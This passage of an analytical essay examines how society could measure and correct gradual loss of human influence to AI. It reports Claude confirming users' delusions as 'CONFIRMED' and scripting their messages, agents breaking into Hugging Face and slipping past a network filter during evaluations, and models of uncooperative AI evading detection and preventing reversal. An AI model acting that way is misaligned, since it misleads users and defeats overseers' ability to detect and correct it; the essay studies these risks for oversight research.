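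The card has no section on the model's effects on society as a whole. The nearest subjects are election integrity, where testers check the model's responses, and the speed of Anthropic's own AI research. Other companies' tests have similar limits. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) notes that leading AI companies typically test for capabilities related to three of the six catastrophic risks the paper examines (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control), but not for those related to gradual loss of control.

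OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes testing the model on difficult requests from real use, and on cases where the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request. However, a test can't include all of that context. A tester can include the earlier messages in a conversation, but not the other 50 applicants who are using the same chatbot.

A good result may not even show that the model is reliable. A few days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on an earlier model's card, objects that most of the testing consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little human supervision, and that outside testers get only days to test.

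Evidence from elsewhere can change conclusions drawn from tests. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low in the card for its next models, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of how chatbots affect people's control over their own lives. Two Anthropic researchers wrote it with two people who had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025, using software that finds patterns without showing researchers the private text.

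They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about wildlife. It might also draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

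Under this definition, losing a skill is not disempowerment by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. A doctor who overlooks growths whenever the AI is off might be disempowered, because she no longer sees her patient's condition accurately.

A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could have one of these effects. They also looked for signs that an effect had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

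| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

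The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing it by the column before it would be misleading. The researchers think its figures are too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

In the severe cases, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". It also wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent such messages and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Claude rarely invented claims outright. More often, users asked for reassurance, Claude gave it, and they built on it. Most users who adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended.

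About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's. That standard is generous, because rating a severe case "moderate" counts as agreement, and the headline figures depend on the distinction between those two ratings. The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise, and Claude's rates may not hold for other companies' chatbots.

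### What users liked, and what changed over a year

The researchers also studied users' reactions, using more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only where users had acted against their values or judgement, probably because the researchers identified these cases partly by users' regret.

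These ratings suggest that a company can't rely on users to report this problem, though they don't show what the same users would have thought of a better answer. The researchers also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, by having it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing from more answers didn't clearly raise or lower the share of disempowering ones. Training with such a preference model might therefore leave the problem roughly unchanged.

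Conversations rated as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That was soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, so the new models probably weren't the whole cause. Personal subjects also became more common, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

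A change in who leaves ratings could produce the same trend. Suppose 600 of 1,000 rated conversations are complaints about failed tasks, and 20 others (2%) have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the complaints, those 20 make up 2.9% of the remaining 700 conversations, even though Claude is treating nobody worse. The researchers mention this possibility and also suggest that people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

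### From a rate to a total

*Who's in Charge?* also applies its rate to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorting reality

That is about 28 million a year, which a reader who saw only the 0.076% might not have guessed, and it is a good reason for companies to work on the problem. But the total counts conversations instead of people, and one person in a crisis may have dozens. There is also no comparison with life before chatbots, when friends, fortune-tellers and internet forums sometimes confirmed people's suspicions too.

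Even a perfect count would not measure society's loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about AI taking over the work that gives people influence. A programmer who gets correct code from Claude contributes to that without being misled. The study's first filter removes purely technical conversations because they have little to do with distorted beliefs or values, but in some of them AI does work that an employer used to pay someone to do.

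Either kind of disempowerment can therefore occur without the other. A country with 76,000 such conversations a day might still have healthy courts, elections and trade unions. Another country might have no such conversations because its chatbots are careful, while a few automated firms pay most of its taxes and its ministers can't overrule the systems that run public services. The researchers accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

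Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and the people in them have stopped expressing their own values in the work, more of the economy and culture will reflect values that nobody chose. Transcripts can't show whether this is happening. Researchers would have to compare what the teams produce with what people produce alone.

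### What counts as an incident

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong outside the laboratory. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a *serious incident* more narrowly. An AI system's failure must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the rules for high-risk systems, a company must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

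These definitions suit events with a date and a victim. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The next month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation that described which agents took part and what they did.

A slow loss of influence is much harder to report. A ministry's officials might accept 92% of AI recommendations one year and 98% four years later. Nobody would have had reason to file a report on any particular day, and perhaps no single decision would have seriously harmed anyone. If three companies supplied the software, none could show that its own product had caused the change.

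Chin uses a broader definition from risk management, in which an event can be a change in "a particular set of circumstances", so ten years of growing dependence would qualify. The OECD's definition of an AI incident is also broad, covering a series of events and harm to communities. But somebody would still have to notice the trend and argue that it was harmful before reporting it, so an incident database could only record a trend that people had already discovered.

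The AI Act also covers *systemic risk*, which sounds closer to what is needed. This means risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must assess these risks before an incident occurs. According to Chin, the EU's code of practice lists four types: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also considers features such as high speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal. A gradual loss of human influence would compound and be hard to reverse, but it would not be fast.

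"Loss of control" could in principle include gradual disempowerment. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people usually use the term to mean they can no longer constrain an AI system. They seldom mean that humanity can no longer get what it cares about, such as a reliable supply of food.

Researchers also need to be careful when they use incident counts to track sudden harms. If reports double while the use of AI triples, reports per use fall by a third. Reports may also rise because journalists start looking harder, even if nothing has become more dangerous.

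### Measuring a population

To find a trend across society, researchers have to choose what to measure and define it before they look at the results. This is easy to get wrong. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it as one quantity minus another. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the subtraction means nothing until both are defined in common units.

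Setting the definition in advance also stops people from choosing whichever figure supports their view. Suppose a researcher checks 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If nothing is changing, the chance that at least one indicator appears to show a change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The researchers then need figures from before AI arrived and a comparison group that has not yet adopted it. A government could help by introducing an AI system in some offices a year or two before others and choosing the order at random. Otherwise the best-run offices might volunteer first, and the researchers would mistake good management for an effect of AI. The human baseline can also move, for example when people in offices without AI pick up the habits of those who use it, and this weakens the comparison.

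These steps would show whether something had changed, but not whether people had lost control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing over decisions is not enough for disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to change those goals later. An indicator of human influence should therefore come with a practical test in which people try to take a decision back.

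### When officials stop overturning the AI

One natural indicator is how often officials overturn an AI system's recommendations. For example, a benefits office might handle 10,000 applications a month, with an AI system recommending whether to pay and an official making the final decision. Officials might overturn 8% of the recommendations in the first year but only 2% by the fifth.

The table shows two ways this could happen, even though it looks like officials are giving up their judgement. All the figures are invented, on the assumption that officials never overturn a correct recommendation.

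| | First year | Fifth year, if the AI improved | Fifth year, if officials stopped checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Share that officials catch | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Recommendations overturned | 800 (8%) | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| Wrong decisions that reach applicants | 200 | 50 | 800 |

The last two columns have the same overturn rate, although one has 16 times as many wrong decisions as the other. A steady rate would be no more reassuring. If managers heard that 2% looked bad and told officials to overturn at least 5%, they could meet the target by changing trivial details, which would make the overturn rate another proxy.

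A better measure would be the share of wrong recommendations that officials catch. Each month, the office could mix 100 fictional applications into the normal work, each with a recommendation that an independent panel had agreed was wrong. Officials would catch about 80 of these errors in the first case and about 20 in the second. The panel would need to reach its answers without AI, and the fictional applications would have to look real enough that officials couldn't recognise them.

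The assessment also depends on figures from before the AI and from other offices. Suppose officials working alone used to make 600 wrong decisions in every 10,000. In the first year with AI there were 200, so applicants were better off. If officials then stopped checking, the 800 wrong decisions would be worse than before the AI arrived. They would look worse still if offices without AI had meanwhile got down to 400 because the ministry simplified its forms.

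The drill could lead to a different conclusion from all of these numbers. The ministry might switch the system off for two weeks and see how many applications officials could decide correctly. It might also change a rule about who qualifies and measure how long decisions take to follow the new rule. An office might do badly at both if nobody there had decided a case unaided for years and only the supplier could alter the system. It would then have lost much of its ability to decide, even if its improved AI was giving applicants the best decisions they had ever had.

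That would still not show who had lost control. Chin and colleagues stress that losing control at a lower level doesn't always mean losing it higher up. The officials might be unable to work without the system, while the minister could still cancel the contract and hire another supplier. The ministry should therefore run the drill at both levels.

Chin and colleagues also list lagging indicators as one way people's monitoring can fail. Appeals are an example, since an applicant may take a year to win one, and by then the office may have lost the staff who could do the work by hand.

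### Problems older than AI

A clear decline in such an indicator would not by itself show that AI had caused it. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or current events. Mowshowitz thought society had already become very bad at pursuing anything it couldn't measure quickly. He thought this problem was serious before machine learning existed and that machine learning had made it much worse.

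Tobias Baumann was more sceptical about AI's part in this. He wrote that people and organisations often pursue what is easy to measure, and that advanced AI might make these "perennial issues" better or worse. He thought difficulty with hard-to-measure goals was a limitation of current machine learning, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue them too. Christiano again pointed to machine learning's reliance on trial and error. He agreed that AI need not always be better at easily measured goals, but said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong.

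Baumann's objection is good, because a long-standing problem is evidence about AI only if someone shows that AI has changed it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend assessing *marginal* risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing technology already allows. But Mowshowitz's comment does not show that AI is harmless. If institutions were already losing sight of what people care about, AI might need to make the problem only slightly worse to disempower people.

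Crime figures, one of Christiano's examples, show what kind of data could separate AI's contribution from other causes. Police forces have long had reasons to record fewer crimes than people suffer. In 2014, Britain's statistics regulator withdrew its quality mark from the police figures for England and Wales because of doubts about how forces recorded crime. England and Wales also have a large household survey, running since the early 1980s, that asks people whether they have been victims of crime. The difference between the survey and the police records is a rough measure of how far the police figures have drifted from the crime people experience, and it can be calculated for years well before modern AI.

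Suppose the share of crimes missing from the records grew by 1 percentage point a year in every police force before AI. Some forces then adopt AI to manage their performance, and the share grows by 3 points a year there and by 1.5 points elsewhere. We can attribute only 1.5 of the adopters' 3 points to AI, because the share also grew by 1.5 points in forces without it. Of that growth, 1 point was already happening before AI, and the other half point was perhaps due to budget cuts. A critic who looked only at the adopters might blame AI for all 3 points.

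Even this estimate would be too high if the forces under most pressure to improve their figures were also the first to buy AI. Researchers could check whether the gap had started to widen before each force adopted AI, and whether it narrowed again in any force that stopped using AI. They could also compare forces that use AI to predict patrol needs with forces that reward officers for what the AI measures, since the reward might matter more than the technology.

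The result could also favour AI. A force might use a language model to read thousands of written complaints that nobody had time to read before, and find crimes missing from its records. The gap would then shrink faster in forces with AI, as Baumann's view allows. If the gap grew equally fast in forces with and without AI, Baumann would have good reason to doubt AI's role in policing. But residents would still have a police force that was working to improve its own figures, and withdrawing the AI would not help them.

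## Would society notice a gradual failure and reverse it?

OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it had kept the earlier version, but a society has no saved version to restore. If a country's officials had stopped checking AI decisions and its budget had come to depend on automated firms, people would have to rebuild skills, taxes and laws while keeping hospitals and courts open.

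Control over individual models may also matter less in future. Goemans (2026) argues that governing models becomes less effective as more of AI's progress comes from outside the model, such as from extra computing power at the time of use, better software around it, or access to restricted data. The effects of very wide AI deployment may become another source of progress. A regulator can order a company to change a model, but that order would not address most of these effects.

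### Using AI to correct AI

In his 2019 comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that a world in which humans had lost only part of their control over the future would be unstable. People with fairly aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and together they would largely reverse harms such as Facebook's manipulation of its users for clicks. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore expected society to end up with either nearly all control over the future or almost none, although he could imagine a patchwork in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control.

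Rohin Shah somewhat expected people to solve the problem in Part I of Christiano's essay by default. The story seemed to him to assume that human reasoning stays as powerful as it is now, but people could use AI to reason better. A voter daunted by a 900-page budget could ask an AI system which hospitals would lose funding under it, then check those pages herself.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, gave a reason to expect people to catch bad proxies early. A system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes before it learns to hide them. If its goal were to lower crime figures, it might first make the crime report form longer, which people would quickly notice. It would need many more attempts to find a method that nobody noticed. After several public failures, people would trust such systems less and adopt them more slowly. Language models weaken this argument somewhat, because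 their training data includes accounts of past scandals, so they don't have to repeat the same mistakes.

A commenter called SoerenMind challenged Shulman's argument, saying that somewhat aligned AI systems may aim at the wrong thing if people ask them to solve alignment. The plan is most plausible if people can check the solutions, but then supervising AI would be relatively easy anyway. In SoerenMind's more hopeful version, people need to build only one system that is somewhat aligned and somewhat smarter than they are. That system helps build a better one, which helps build the next, and so on, as long as alignment keeps improving along with intelligence.

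Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also accepted that the period of drift in Part I might look quite brief to an onlooker, because he expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before technology transformed everything. Shulman's view on this point was close to his. But a short drift also gives people less time to notice it.

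### The resistance that gradual stories leave out

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks people would act against a gradual failure, not just notice it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes the risks worse, as when economic trouble weakens trust and weak trust deepens the trouble. He says they leave out feedback that checks the risks, as when layoffs lead to strikes and strikes lead to limits on automation. He thinks this omission makes people seem passive in their own decline.

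Jedlička describes several ways events could take a different course. People act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and workers who blame AI for their layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resist systems that seem to limit their freedom. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry could form a political bloc to defend it, and those who lost their jobs could form another to oppose it. He notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

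Countries will probably also take different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of worker protection and social security than the United States, and China's ruling party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a global and permanent loss of human influence, but AI could disempower people in one country while another kept it under control.

Jedlička suggests that people's expectations of powerful AI could change how it develops before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", the point at which their responses become strong enough to redirect AI development. If the public believed a prediction of disaster, they might then prevent it, even if the predicted failure was gradual.

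He doesn't promise a good outcome, since a government that crushes an uprising may emerge stronger and delay change for decades. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from the societies that survived. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

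Jedlička's critique is persuasive against the idea of a smooth, unopposed slide, but less persuasive as a reason to expect correction, because resistance can fail. His own historical example is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament responded by making machine-breaking punishable by death, and the factories spread. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold it back, so their disagreement with Jedlička is partly about whether a revolt would succeed.

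### When reform goes wrong

In Christiano's 2019 story, many ordinary people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong. There may be large populist movements for reform, but he expects most of them to be badly directed. For example, voters angry about unemployment might get one unpopular chatbot banned, and employers would immediately switch to its competitors.

Educated people would also disagree about whether there was a problem, because the forces taking control away from people look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano thinks people would have legitimate arguments about whether the AI systems' aims were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A reformer would have to persuade people to give up visible gains to prevent a loss that experts still disputed.

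Some states might still slow down, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily, much as owners who sometimes overrule their AI would fall behind those who never do. Caution would still be possible, since a country that falls behind can still have allies and nuclear weapons, and its neighbours may not want to attack it. But Christiano's argument weakens Jedlička's point about divergence, because a cautious country might not stay independent of a reckless one.

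On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why he thinks people would eventually be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. He imagined a world with the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, where people had no other way to get the work done. Nearly all the actors in that world would be AI systems that didn't want the change reversed, and together they would be powerful enough to stop people from reversing it.

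The argument applies only late in the process, because neither obstacle is serious while a business can still hire people to replace its AI. So Christiano and the optimists could agree that society can correct an early mistake but disagree about whether it would notice the mistake in time.

### A race between repair and evasion

*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a disagreement over whether we'll see and fix problems as they arise or the important ones will stay hidden until we lose control. To study the question, the group built a mathematical model that covers only the AI labour used to build more AI. In the model, cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, while uncooperative labour makes this harder.

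The model has two stocks of labour, cooperative and uncooperative, and two stocks of knowledge. Each kind of labour tends to reproduce itself in the next generation, but cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative AI develop ways to detect and repair misbehaviour, while uncooperative AI develops ways to evade detection and repair. Automation also makes misbehaviour harder to see, because larger and faster systems are harder to follow.

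| Assumption | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Uncooperative share of AI labour today | 5% |
| Share of misbehaviour that developers detect | 50% |
| Leakage from cooperative labour | 6.2% |
| How well uncooperative labour reproduces, compared with cooperative labour | equally well |
| Effectiveness of evasion, compared with detection | twice as effective |

On these estimates, the uncooperative share of AI labour rises from 5% and settles at about 25%. At that point, 75 of every 100 units are cooperative and 25 are uncooperative. The cooperative units accidentally produce about 4.7 uncooperative ones, and the uncooperative units reproduce themselves, which makes 29.7. By then developers detect and fix only about 19% of these, down from 28% today, because evasion has improved. That leaves 24. Some repairs discard work, for instance when a filter blocks an output, so the total also falls to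 about 96, and the uncooperative share stays at 24 out of 96, or 25%.

EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as a high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows that the result depends heavily on them.

| Change | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | about 25% |
| Leakage falls by half | just under 10% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces 30% less well | about 10% |
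| Developers monitor three times as much | about 10% |
| Developers repair known faults six times as fast | about 10% |
| Developers repair known faults almost instantly | about 8% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | about 1.5% |

Even nearly instant repair leaves the share at about 8%, because developers can't fix what they haven't detected. This gives some mathematical support to the worry that a list of quick corrections is weak evidence about the faults nobody found. But the last row matters more. In the model, every kind of misbehaviour can spread to later systems. EleutherAI accepts that this isn't true today but expects it to become more true. A reader who doubts that expectation has little reason to accept the 25%, but slightly more pessimistic assumptions lead to a complete takeover in the model.

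The model is more useful for judging whether society would notice. In it, people never hand over control at a single moment. On the central path, the share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI starts to contribute as much as people do to building AI, if automation keeps growing at its assumed rate. When EleutherAI ran the model many times with different assumptions, 35% of the runs ended well. That figure was 60% for runs in which developers saw no more misbehaviour at the point of equal contribution than they see today, and 29% for the rest. Observed misbehaviour is therefore a real but imperfect warning, since every good path had a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of its own indefinitely.

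EleutherAI found support for one of its predictions. Anthropic has repeatedly tested the same older models with newer audits, which have tended to find more misbehaviour. The newer audits might be stricter, but the pattern is what one would expect if the earlier ones had missed a lot.

The model has two large gaps when applied to a whole society. It holds policy fixed, so no government tightens the rules when misbehaviour rises, which is the kind of omission Jedlička complains about. EleutherAI also left gradual disempowerment out of scope, so if perfectly cooperative AI did all the work and people lost their influence as a result, that outcome would count as a success in the model.

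### Turning grievance into law

*Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, a project from the 2026 AI Safety Camp, does include the public. In its model, AI growth causes harm, harm causes public grievance, and grievance leads to regulation that slows AI down. Activists speed up the last step and industry lobbying obstructs it. The project's main finding is that pressure weakens or arrives late at each of the many steps from harm to regulation.

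A small companion model gives a condition for regulation to catch up. Let the gap be the amount by which AI's capabilities exceed the limits on them. The gap lets capabilities grow at a rate *a*, and people turn it into new limits at a rate *r*, so

change in the gap per year = (*a* − *r*) × gap

If *a* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3, the gap grows about sevenfold in ten years. If *r* is 0.6, the gap shrinks by nearly two thirds over the same period and AI's capabilities level off. These rates are invented. A more advanced starting point changes the size of the gap but not whether it closes. In reality, delays would make the problem harder, because people would be responding to the gap as it was some years earlier.

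For a gradual failure, *r* could be low. The project notes that public grievance usually grows after major events that make headlines, although its model smooths these into an average rate. A slow loss of influence may produce few such events. However, the project also notes that people can overreact and politicians can act before voters ask them to, and either would raise *r*.

None of this is a forecast. The modellers put most quantities on a scale from 0 to 1 and revised the model when its results seemed implausible to them, so the results' agreement with their expectations isn't independent evidence. They have not yet tested how much changing the settings affects the results.

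### What people responded to in 2025 and 2026

Companies can act quickly after a clear event. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The next month it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent slipped past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Both faults left logs that staff could read, and both pauses were expensive enough to show that OpenAI took the faults somewhat seriously.

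In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Amodei was responding to a trend, which counts against the view that people act only after accidents. But that trend was the growing power of AI, which companies measure closely, and outside evaluators would not necessarily notice officials or voters losing influence.

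The harder steps require rivals to take part. Later that month, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Christiano's warning about states that slow down seems to match how at least one government already thinks.

The evidence from new laws is mixed. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses such as hiring and access to public benefits, and mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Lawmakers wrote this before anyone had shown a general decline in officials' judgement, so they were trying to prevent a slow harm. But in July 2026 the EU postponed these high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 for practical reasons, including unfinished technical standards. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child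 sexual abuse material, which have identifiable victims, and these bans apply earlier, from December 2026, as the National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

China has acted on a slower harm. Its rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026, and the *South China Morning Post* reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies would withdraw products. The draft rules asked providers to watch for users who became emotionally dependent. This is a good example for Jedlička, because one country dealt with a gradual problem while others mostly left it to companies. But the harm is to individual users, whom a provider can identify from their conversations.

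Jedlička also cites protests over AI's future effects, including hunger strikes in 2025 and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The writers won limits on studios' use of AI before it had replaced many of them. They had a strong union, a contract up for renewal, and employers who could not yet make programmes without them. Writers who waited until AI could do the job would have much less to bargain with.

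### How long Facebook took

Shulman gives Facebook's pursuit of clicks as an example of a harm that people would reverse. Its history is long enough to show how correction works without advanced AI. Facebook ranked posts by a measurable proxy, the reactions they attracted, and kept adjusting that proxy. Most of what outsiders know about the later adjustments comes from internal documents, which Merrill and Oremus described in a 2021 *Washington Post* article, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*.

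| Year | What happened | Years since 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Facebook starts sorting its main feed by popularity | 0 |
| 2014 | It announces changes to show fewer misleading "clickbait" headlines | 5 |
| 2017 | It counts an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes | 8 |
| 2019 | Its data scientists confirm that posts attracting angry reactions are more likely to contain misinformation | 10 |
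| 2020 | It stops giving angry reactions any weight | 11 |
| 2021 | Leaked documents reveal this history to the public | 12 |
| 2023 | EU law makes the largest platforms offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user | 14 |

The history fits Christiano's account of people improving proxies for a while. Facebook fixed one fault in 2014 and introduced another in 2017. The 2020 fix also gives the optimists some support, because it worked. Users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were no less active on the site. But Facebook took three years to make the fix, even though it did the company little harm.

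Nobody has settled how much harm the ranking did. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political views did not become measurably less polarised. The ranking may have had little effect on polarisation, or three months may have been too short, since the users' friends, newspapers and politicians had spent a decade adapting to the ranked feed. An experiment on individual users can't distinguish these explanations.

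AI might help society correct such a failure sooner. Shah's argument suggests that regulators with good AI systems could have tested the feed from outside years earlier. But the harm might also grow faster. On EleutherAI's central path, the uncooperative share passes the danger line within about a year and a half of AI matching people's contribution, while Facebook took five years to announce its changes on clickbait.

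Better reasoning would also not have removed every delay. Facebook's staff understood the problem with angry reactions by 2019. The public learned of it two years later because an employee, Frances Haugen, copied thousands of pages and gave them to journalists and regulators. If obedient AI systems had been doing the data scientists' work, there might have been no employee to leak the documents.
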